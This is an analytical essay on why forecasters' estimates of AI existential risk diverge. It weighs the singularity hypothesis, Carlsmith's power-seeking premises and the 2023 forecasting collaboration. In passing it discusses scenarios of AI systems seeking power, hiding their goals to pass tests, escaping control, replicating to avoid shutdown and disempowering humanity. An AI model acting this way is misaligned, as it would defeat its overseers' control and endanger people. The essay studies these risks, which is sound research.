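The more general advice to "reduce our concern" about AI comes from *Summary*, someone else's forum post condensing the working paper. The advice applies only to concern based on the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument or similar considerations.

Thorstad is also writing about arguments, while the critics' claim is about people, and an argument can need a premise that many worried people don't use. Thorstad lists an argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, among those that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. Carlsmith may still expect rapid self-improvement, but it isn't a premise of the argument.

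### Replies to the inference

One reply is that AI could become powerful without becoming superintelligent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the danger of AI systems that seek power from the singularity hypothesis, and treat the hypothesis as only one reason to expect such systems to succeed. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of systems that are capable but not superintelligent could cooperate. Some of the tournament's participants argued that people might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

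*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who think critics often mistake several possible paths to catastrophe for a single chain of steps, in which refuting one step defeats the whole argument. Ruling out one of several paths removes only that path's share of the risk. If six percentage points of someone's 10% estimate come from self-improvement, ruling out self-improvement should leave about 4%.

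This reply doesn't show that anyone's estimate should be high. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments they review as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability, and a merely plausible story about copied software or automated armies would not justify a 25% risk estimate. The reply also doesn't provide the account Thorstad asks for of how such systems would destroy humanity.

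A second reply accepts that speed matters but holds that less of it is enough for concern. *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the papers by Bales and Davidson above, distinguishes a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly states that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

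Ord's mathematics helps explain why the weaker version could be enough. He argues that growth toward infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time needed to build each new generation of AI would have to shrink toward zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. In one of his examples, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. If AI capability followed that curve even briefly, the lack of a vertical asymptote would make little difference to a rival.

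Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also plans for dangers without assuming sudden leaps in capability. It assumes that capability won't jump if computing power and research effort increase smoothly. But it allows that AI could speed up research, in which case research effort itself might increase very quickly.

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion," and complained that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. He is right that evidence for modest acceleration isn't evidence for the hypothesis he attacked. For estimating risk, however, the important question is how large a lead AI would need before people could no longer correct it. Commenters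 on *Summary* disagreed about this. One compared short-lived acceleration to population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Another thought the break would come as soon as humans were no longer the smartest agents and had lost control of their fate, however long the growth lasted.

In the same interview, Thorstad said he had chosen the singularity hypothesis because it was the only argument for existential risk developed enough to answer, and that he thought it was already becoming a little less popular. He also said some people shared his doubts about it but had other reasons to worry about AI. If he is right, the critics' claim may fit the older literature better than it fits people who give high estimates today. But some of these people expect AI, if it doesn't kill us, to protect humanity from nearly every later danger, and he argued that powers like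 that have to come from "a singularity story."

### Three predictions

If high estimates depend on rapid self-improvement, and this explains why other people's estimates are so much lower, forecasts should show three things:

1. People with high risk estimates think rapid self-improvement is more likely than people with low estimates do.
2. When both sides suppose that it happens, their risk estimates come close together.
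3. When they suppose that it doesn't happen, the high estimates fall sharply.

The invented forecasters Ada and Ben fit all three if "rapid growth" means rapid self-improvement. Another invented pair fits only the first.

| | Chance of rapid self-improvement | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 80% | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Evan | 20% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.3% |

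Most of the disagreement between Dora and Evan must come from something other than self-improvement, such as whether people could control AI or how far to trust a long theoretical argument. If Evan adopted Dora's 80% for self-improvement, his estimate of overall risk would rise only to 0.45%, and if Dora became certain that self-improvement wouldn't happen, hers would fall only to 20%. A survey that asked only about self-improvement and overall risk would still seem to support the critics, because Dora thinks self-improvement is four times as likely as Evan does. A willingness to trust long theoretical arguments might even explain why Dora expects self-improvement.

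People with high estimates might lower them sharply if they assumed no self-improvement, yet still disagree widely with people who have low estimates when both assume it happens. This is true of Ada and Cleo, so the critics would correctly explain Ada's worry but not Cleo's lack of it. Some people expect a singularity and welcome it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would end illness and poverty, and Yudkowsky originally founded an institute to bring it about sooner. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the singularity has begun and will be "hugely positive," though they dispute that it has begun.

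In the opposite case, the two sides agree about the danger if AI improves itself rapidly, but the worried side's estimate stays high even without rapid self-improvement. The skeptics would then have to expect rapid self-improvement to be alarmed, while the worried side would have enough other reasons for alarm.

For estimates as low as those in the 2023 collaboration, the critics' view also requires skeptics to think rapid self-improvement is nearly impossible. A skeptic might put the overall risk at 0.10%, but at 20% if rapid self-improvement happened. That skeptic can give rapid self-improvement at most a 0.5% chance, because 0.5% of 20% is 0.10%. If the skeptic thought it was merely unlikely, with a 5% chance for example, the overall estimate would have to be at least 1%.

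The results will also depend on how a question defines self-improvement and what deadline it sets. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include people doing almost all the work with some help from AI, which is already happening, so a useful question has to describe something much stronger. If the question covers only the years to 2030, a worried forecaster who assumes no rapid self-improvement by then may still expect it in 2035 and keep most of the original estimate. A small fall would then be only weak evidence that the estimate depends on something else. It would be much stronger evidence if the forecaster had assumed no rapid self-improvement before 2100.

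## The view that AI goals, control and human response matter more

To destroy humanity on its own, even a very capable AI system would need goals that conflict with human survival, a way to escape control, and the means to kill almost everyone before society stopped it. A second explanation of the gap between high and low risk estimates is that people disagree mainly about these conditions. If so, they would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed on how quickly AI will improve.

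According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the main disagreements between the skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration included AI goals, the difficulty of killing everyone and society's response, as well as how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities.

### Whether AI would have dangerous goals

Both groups thought an AI system could develop dangerous goals, but the skeptics saw no strong reason to expect those goals over the many others it might have. One put the chance that a superintelligent system would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected a few fellow skeptics would find that high. He thought such a system might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on earth.

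Doubt about AI goals alone can't produce an extinction estimate as low as 0.10%. If extinction required an AI system with that goal, a 15% chance of such a system would lower the risk only about sevenfold. The other conditions would have to lower it another 150-fold.

The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim in the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument that resources and survival help with most goals. One member argued that this applies even to systems with limited goals, and that it is hard to write constraints that prevent it. The skeptics replied that such arguments show only that dangerous behavior is possible. They also thought that deception and violence would use up an AI system's time and energy and expose it to retaliation, and that people would catch a deceptive system before it became superintelligent.

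The groups also disagreed about what AI learns from human data. One skeptic expected advanced systems to absorb human values from their training and from the earlier systems they were built on. A concerned participant answered that a person can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal. An AI system might likewise learn to imitate people without acquiring their motives, then act quite differently in a new situation. This is a good reason not to treat good behavior in training as proof of good goals, but it is little help in estimating how often the goals would be bad.

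Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 from three causes. The participants' answers give some idea of how much these arguments matter.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

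When people misuse AI, they supply the motive, so disagreement about AI's goals is no longer relevant. The groups are still 17-fold apart on misuse, but that is much less than 600-fold. If they disagreed mainly about how capable AI will become, we would expect a wider gap on misuse. However, a murderous group of people might need less advanced AI than an AI that had to defeat humanity alone would, so beliefs about capability could still explain some of the difference between the ratios.

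### Control and society's response

Skeptics expected testing, security and legal restrictions to keep AI under control. One complained that AI experts undervalue guardrails that are very good but not perfect. Others thought people would react strongly to a growing threat, or that rival AI systems would have their own reasons to stop a deadly one. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

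The concerned group had less confidence in both the engineering and the institutions. Its members thought it would be very difficult to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. One noted that many competent people had worked on the problem with limited success. Another accused the leading companies of skipping straightforward safety measures. Competition could make this worse, because countries that expect large economic gains from AI will be reluctant to hold back. One participant added that building a safe system isn't enough if someone else later builds a dangerous one, unless the safe system can stop it.

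Several of the collaboration's quick forecasts concern control and response. The table shows the median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if a given event happens by 2030. The groups' initial medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
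| A capable language model that demonstrably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| An AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 15% | 0.10% |
| A declared war between major powers lasting at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

An agreed solution to alignment would have the largest effect, reducing the gap between the medians from about 25 percentage points to 2 and their ratio from 250 to 20. The concerned group's median would still be 22.78% if evaluators did not find the dangerous capabilities described in the study's strongest convergent crux. Most of that group's estimate therefore seems to depend on alignment remaining unsolved.

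That is partly built into the question, since anyone whose main fear is misaligned AI will be less afraid once people know how to align it. The forecast also does more to explain why the concerned group's estimates are high than why the skeptics' are low. Skeptics may have ignored the solution because they already expected people to control AI, or because they doubted the panel that the concerned group would choose to decide whether a solution existed. Rosenberg and colleagues caution that the forecasts may mostly reflect how closely participants expect that panel's opinion to match the real danger.

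Both groups also thought a solution by 2030 was unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 25%, and sees a 5% chance that a solution will lower that estimate to 2%, must raise it to about 26.2% if no solution appears. The skeptic's estimate stays near 0.10% either way, so the two should expect to disagree slightly more after 2030. For the pair with the median result, the expected increase in disagreement is about 2%.

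The other events are harder to interpret because the forecasts mostly don't measure the events' direct effects. Several concerned participants said that the language model would reassure them because it would require a much better theoretical understanding of AI. Similarly, a six-month pause would be only a short delay in the period before 2100, but an enforced treaty would show that governments can act together.

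The concerned group may have underestimated how much society's response affected its own views. Its members often expected particular policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their risk estimates during the study as governments began to pay attention. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown in research looked more likely. In the closing survey, some skeptics named society's reaction as the main disagreement between the groups, but no concerned participant named policy.

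### Whether killing everyone would stay difficult

Many skeptics thought even a hostile and powerful AI system would struggle to kill everyone by 2100. People live in remote places, and some skeptics doubted that robots would be good enough to reach them. The concerned group replied that AI could work through computer systems, or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it. They added that survivors would occupy land and resources the system could use. One participant argued that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about sparing the rest.

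One of the quick forecasts supports the idea that this matters more to skeptics. Participants considered a scenario in which, in 2030, top superforecasters gave more than a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The median skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.75% if that happened and 0.19% if it didn't. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25% either way.

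The median probability given to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Comparing these medians is a rough test of how much of the disagreement is explained by the difficulty of killing everyone. If the groups disagreed only about whether anyone would survive such a disaster, the medians should have been similar.

Dividing the final estimates of existential catastrophe by these figures gives the implied chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. It is about 63% for the concerned group (20% divided by 32%) and 12% for the skeptics (0.12% divided by 1%). The 167-fold gap between the final estimates is therefore the product of two smaller gaps:

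167 ≈ 32 × 5.2

The 32-fold gap concerns whether AI will kill most people, and the 5.2-fold gap concerns whether the disaster will then kill the survivors. On a logarithmic scale, the second gap accounts for about a third of the total. This split is approximate because the medians come from different people, but disagreement about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors clearly leaves most of the total gap unexplained.

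Neither question covers an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. One reader of the study thought its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the takeover risk he saw, because he expected the economy to grow and the AI systems in charge to keep some people alive. Someone can be very worried about losing control of AI and still give a fairly low probability of extinction.

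### Six premises about power-seeking AI

A separate forecasting exercise does cover loss of control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises. He estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, gives his original estimate as roughly 5% by 2070. He raised it above 10% a year later.

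The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises, which concern AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered alone. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

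| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
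| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.21% | 24.6 | 100% |

The ratios multiply, so the last column uses their logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 8 is 0.903 and that of 24.6 is 1.391, so the fifth premise accounts for 0.903/1.391, or 65%, of the gap. A negative share means the superforecasters gave the premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, which on its own would have made their final estimate higher than his.

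The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the technology and incentives existing and to alignment being difficult, but they were much more optimistic about what would happen afterward. They estimated that even after badly aligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, there would be only a 5% chance of the problem growing until humanity permanently lost power. This fits the idea that people disagree about control and society's response, and, at least for this group, does not support the claim that low estimates come from thinking alignment is easy.

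The sixth premise concerns how bad the loss of power would be, which is largely a question of values. Without that premise, the gap is about tenfold, and nearly all of it comes from disagreement about whether AI would disempower humanity.

The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, almost five times the product of their medians for the six premises, so their final estimate differs from Carlsmith's about fivefold rather than 25-fold. Medians from separate questions don't necessarily multiply to the median overall answer. Some people's direct estimates also conflicted with their own answers on the premises. In the first round, one superforecaster put the overall risk at 15%, although that person's six answers multiply to only 0.4%. The split therefore explains the difference between the two sets of premises better than the difference between the two final estimates. But the result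 doesn't depend on the second round, because with the September medians the gap is about sixfold and the same three premises account for all of it.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that dividing the risk this way may push estimates down. He would ask what must go right to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than what must go wrong for one to happen, as Carlsmith does. Multiplying probabilities also compounds small errors. If someone understates the probability of each of six premises by a fifth, the product will be only 26% of what it should be.

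Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report. His overall estimate was 0.00002%, yet he gave the first premise 75%, ten points more than Carlsmith. He gave the premise about alignment difficulty 0.1% and the one about disempowerment 0.5%. On a logarithmic scale, these two premises account for about 84% of his difference from Carlsmith, and alignment difficulty makes up more than half of that share. Thorstad is a leading critic of the singularity hypothesis, but he also strongly doubted that alignment would be hard. His doubts about growth may have contributed to his 0.5% for disempowerment.

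### How researchers divide the risk among scenarios

The critics' claim is partly about what AI safety researchers fear, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, mostly at leading organizations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to be responsible:

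- One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence during training and eventually take it from people.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence.
- AI makes a catastrophic war between people possible or more likely.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

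Only the first of these scenarios specifies a fast takeoff. Respondents gave it a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, as they did each of the other four, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The averages were higher, between 15% and 25% for every option, because some respondents gave one scenario most of the probability. At least one respondent gave the fast-takeoff scenario 70% or more.

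Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10%. If fast takeoff accounts for the median share of that risk, ruling it out would leave roughly 9%. If it accounts for the highest possible average share, ruling it out would leave 7.5%. Neither drop is large enough to support the claim that high estimates generally depend on a fast takeoff by a single system. Also, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for that scenario since their first year in the field. Some may have done so because other disasters now seemed likely to happen first, without changing their minds about how fast AI could improve.

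The survey can't show that the remaining risk involves slow progress, because several influence-seeking systems might also improve very quickly, and faster AI research could contribute to a war. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may overlap, and respondents' median rating of their own confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers today may divide the risk differently.

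### Whether fear of losing control assumes fast progress

A belief that people will lose control of AI may depend on a belief about how fast AI will improve, as it does in the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument. Asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant in the collaboration wrote that misaligned AI would not obviously cause catastrophe if progress were very continuous, because many systems of similar ability might have reason to protect existing institutions.

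Carlsmith's reviewers made similar connections. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the disempowerment premise a 20% probability, thought people could correct AI fairly easily unless its abilities suddenly shot up or many systems coordinated to deceive people for a long time. The first premise covers only whether certain systems will be possible by 2070, not how suddenly their abilities would grow.

An invented example shows how beliefs about speed could affect estimates for the fifth premise. Suppose two people agree that, once AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, the chance that it goes on to disempower humanity is 60% if its abilities are growing very fast and 2% if they aren't. The first person thinks very fast growth is 66% likely and so gives the premise about 40%, as Carlsmith did. The second thinks it is 5% likely and so gives the premise about 5%, like the superforecasters. Their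 estimates would differ eightfold entirely because of their beliefs about speed, although the disagreement would appear to be about control.

The same two answers could also come from people who agree about speed. If both think very fast growth is 50% likely, one might put the chance of disempowerment at 70% with it and 10% without it, which averages to 40%. The other might say 8% and 2%, which averages to 5%. Carlsmith didn't ask forecasters to suppose any particular rate of growth, so his exercise can't distinguish these cases.

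Some reasons to expect control to fail do not depend on rapid capability growth. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who gave Carlsmith's scenario a probability above 77%, expected society to handle the problem so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it were not very hard. He may also have expected faster progress than Carlsmith did, but extra time helps only if people use it. Companies could ignore warnings for years because their rivals were doing the same, and a system that concealed its goals might pass every test in the meantime. Smaller disruptions caused by AI could also weaken governments and economies over decades until they could not cope with a crisis.

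Among the conditions in dispute, the speed of AI progress seems to affect society's response most, because laws and international agreements take time. It somewhat affects how hard it would be to kill everyone, since an AI system might first need better robots or weapons. It affects an AI system's goals much less. Slower progress gives researchers more chances to find and correct bad goals, but it doesn't make those goals less likely to arise.

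## The view that starting assumptions and trust matter more

The disagreements over AI goals, control and society's response may have a common source that has little to do with AI. People who expect the world to change slowly, and who distrust long theoretical arguments, will tend to give a low probability to every step toward catastrophe. Moderate differences at each step can then multiply into a much larger one. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, all equally likely. The median skeptic's initial 0.10% implies a chance of about 18% for each step, and the median concerned participant's 25% implies about 71%. These estimates are about fourfold apart on each step but 250-fold apart overall, and agreeing about any one step would still leave the two about 63-fold apart.

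### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, and one participant added that the other human species had disappeared too. If AI follows that precedent, people will be in grave danger once it far surpasses them.

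Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the study, one seems to have done so because they learned more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

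The groups also broke the problem down in opposite ways. The skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, a method that a concerned participant with the alias Teshi called "default-success." Teshi used a "default-failure" method, listing what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the long chain of things that must go wrong.

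Both methods are valid and give the same answer if the probabilities are accurate, but each tends to lead people to a different answer. If survival requires four things to go right and each is 93% likely, the risk is about 25%. For the risk to be 0.10%, each would have to be 99.975% likely, and few people would choose that number unprompted. Lifland made much the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises.

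### What eight weeks of argument changed

The skeptics' median estimate barely rose, even though they could explain the case for concern by the end. Their summaries covered the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, the speed of recent progress and developers' incentives to be careless. The concerned group knew the skeptics' view that killing everyone would be hard and that the arguments for risk lacked real-world evidence. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group's understanding of their views, although some people still felt misunderstood. These results suggest that the skeptics' low estimates did not simply reflect a failure to understand the case for concern.

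Unfamiliarity may matter more in other groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew less about AI safety concepts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Learning the concepts could make people worry, or worried people could be more likely to learn them. Either way, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the views of skeptics who typically spent 80 hours on the project.

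The lack of movement in participants' views is weaker evidence for a clash of worldviews than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new facts, but they acknowledge that discussion gave participants little new evidence about what AI will do. Two people who disagreed only about how fast AI will improve in the 2040s could have talked throughout April and May 2023 without finding out who was right.

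Opponents who work together on other subjects also often change their beliefs only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies with their opponents, which the forecasters could not do for the year 2100.

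"Worldview" can also mean several things, including beliefs about AI itself. The survey of AI experts describes two outlooks, AI as an uncontrollable agent and AI as a controllable tool. These fit the explanation based on goals and control better than one based on assumptions people bring from elsewhere. Moral values don't seem to be the main source of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, which analyzed arguments that AI's proponents and critics made on a popular podcast, found that the two sides differed mostly over causes and predictions. It covers only the reasons speakers gave, which may not be the ones that persuaded them.

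### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The table gives each group's median answers, which come from different people and so may not be exactly consistent with each other.

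| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Percent of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.67% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.39% | 2.43% |

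Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that any change would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened, rather than simply planning to follow their friends. But that makes the questions informative for almost anyone. Experts might change their minds because of a safety breakthrough, a disaster, a new treaty or an unexpected slowdown in AI progress, so even someone who cared only about the speed of progress would want to know their opinions.

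The contrast between the groups is better evidence of distrust, but one question asks whether superforecasters will become more worried, while the other asks whether alignment researchers will become less worried. Skeptics already think these researchers worry too much, so they would learn little from seeing them worry less. A fairer comparison would also ask how skeptics would respond if the researchers doubled their estimates. The skeptics were also open to some evidence from outside their own circle. Their median estimate would rise to 1% if evaluators such as ARC Evals found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, the same level as if superforecasters changed their minds.

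The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent in the study. For the pair with the median result, its answer should widen the disagreement by 10.33%. Riley, in the concerned group, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley saw a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, in which case Riley's own estimate would fall to 15%. Otherwise it would have to rise to 33.8%. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way.

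The study's method of combining their two probabilities gives the event a 4.8% chance, so it probably won't happen, in which case Riley becomes slightly more worried and Claire doesn't change. Expected disagreement rises from 2.59 to 2.86 on the logarithmic scale, an increase of 10.33%. The gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 32.9, slightly less than the 33.1 that Rosenberg and colleagues give.

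The gap widens because Claire thinks the researchers are much less likely to change their minds than Riley does. If the calculation used only Riley's 20%, the expected gap in points would stay at 30. This figure does not measure distrust. If Claire trusted the researchers enough to halve the one-in-a-billion estimate when they halved theirs, the result would still be about 10.4%.

### Blake and Wesley

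A recorded call between the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Wesley shows how the same uncertainty can reassure one person and alarm another. Wesley described a car on a highway with a stuck accelerator, no working brakes and an engine that keeps getting more powerful. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, so a forecaster who relied on that record would predict more safe driving. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but was fairly sure it would happen unless someone fixed the engine. Wesley thought the main question was whether the situation was stable, and that debating the tires or the traffic would not answer it.

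Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting that the car would crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake was suspicious that the dangerous period happened to match the lifetimes of people alive today, and called this thinking almost "pre-Copernican." People also live under different governments, have different bodies and respond differently to disease and threats, which would make them harder and slower to wipe out.

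Blake took comfort in how much nobody could foresee, because the prediction of extinction was a theory and "reality usually overwhelms theory." Wesley agreed that AI could turn out in many ways but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive."

Complexity alone doesn't favor either side. Surprises will tend to prevent extinction if it requires a particular sequence of events, but if survival requires people to keep control of something increasingly powerful, surprises could make them lose control. Judging which side complexity favors therefore requires knowing which of these situations AI resembles, and that depends partly on facts about AI.

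The two also had more in common than their estimates suggest. Wesley did not start by giving humanity even odds of surviving the century. He thought only something extraordinary could threaten its survival, and that a species that was to humans what humans are to chimpanzees would qualify. He asked Blake to imagine aliens who were far more intelligent than people and needed an atmosphere without oxygen. If Blake would still expect humans to survive for a very long time, they disagreed about how hard humans are to kill. If Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI would be anything like those aliens, and a general respect for precedent would not explain the gap between their estimates.

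Earlier in the call, the moderator had asked Blake about two possible reasons, both about timing. Either sufficiently powerful AI was unlikely to arrive in time, or it might arrive but need much longer than a century to kill everyone. "I don't know. Either/or," Blake replied.

### Arguments with many steps

The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Blake objected that well-reasoned warnings had often not come true, citing the population bomb, the Halley's Comet scare and the Y2K computer bug. These examples show that a plausible story is not enough. But a list of past warnings of human extinction could contain only ones that did not come true, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

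In the comments on a forum post by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, suggested why the two groups argue differently. Nobody has ever built AI that matches people at everything, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains so automated that they could run without human labor. Skeptics can point to this record, while the concerned group needs a long argument to explain why the future will be different. Its members might therefore use such arguments because of what they believe about AI, not because they especially like theory.

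David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, thought that this was probably right but that it did not help the concerned group. He argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that needing one doesn't make it more reliable. He wrote that "this is not a sporting contest" in which a side earns credit for defending a difficult position. He also thought it a bad sign that the argument had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

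Alex Lawsen, who took part in the 2023 study, replied that the institute had chosen those people for their skepticism. Their forecasting records were mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several concerned participants had records as good or better. Mathers answered that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had not been chosen for skepticism, had not been persuaded either.

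Mathers is right that the difficulty of arguing for a claim is no reason to believe it. However, distrust of long arguments is a much better reason for lowering an estimate than for lowering it all the way to 0.10%. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 5% chance that the concerned group's reasoning is sound, and that the risk is 25% if it is and 0.10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should then be about 1.3%. Even with a 1% chance, it should be 0.35%. Mathers did not claim that the true risk was about 0.10%.

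It is also unclear how long the argument needs to be. Wesley thought the case was simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Mathers was also more moved by the simple idea that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could leave them in control, though he considered the analogy with past conquests weak because people get to design the AI. Even a simple version depends on details that the longer arguments try to supply, such as how much progress people will make and how soon.

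Mathers also questioned whether this should be called a difference in worldview without knowing if the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects too. If its members make an exception for AI, they may just be attached to the conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as an open question, along with whether personality matters. Some early readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experience, but nobody had tested it. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for other threats, which offers a little support for a difference that extends beyond AI.

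### Whether this is separate from doubt about rapid growth

"The world changes slowly" is itself a belief about the pace of change, and it can lead directly to doubts about self-improving AI. In a forum discussion during the study, the skeptic Kim pointed out that many technologies had helped to produce more of themselves without causing runaway growth. Books spread the knowledge needed to print books, trucks carried truck parts, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips. Kim added that AI companies could already employ far more researchers but choose not to because of the cost. Progress therefore might not accelerate if AI researchers cost about as much as human ones.

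The concerned participant Xander replied with a theory of economic growth, arguing that the main limit on past growth was the number of people inventing things and that AI would remove it. A company can build a data center in much less time than the twenty years or so it takes to raise a new generation, and AI researchers would probably cost far less than human ones. Kim's trust in precedent and Xander's trust in theory led them to opposite forecasts about AI growth. Critics who attribute high risk estimates to belief in rapid self-improvement could accept this and say that starting assumptions matter because they determine people's beliefs about growth.

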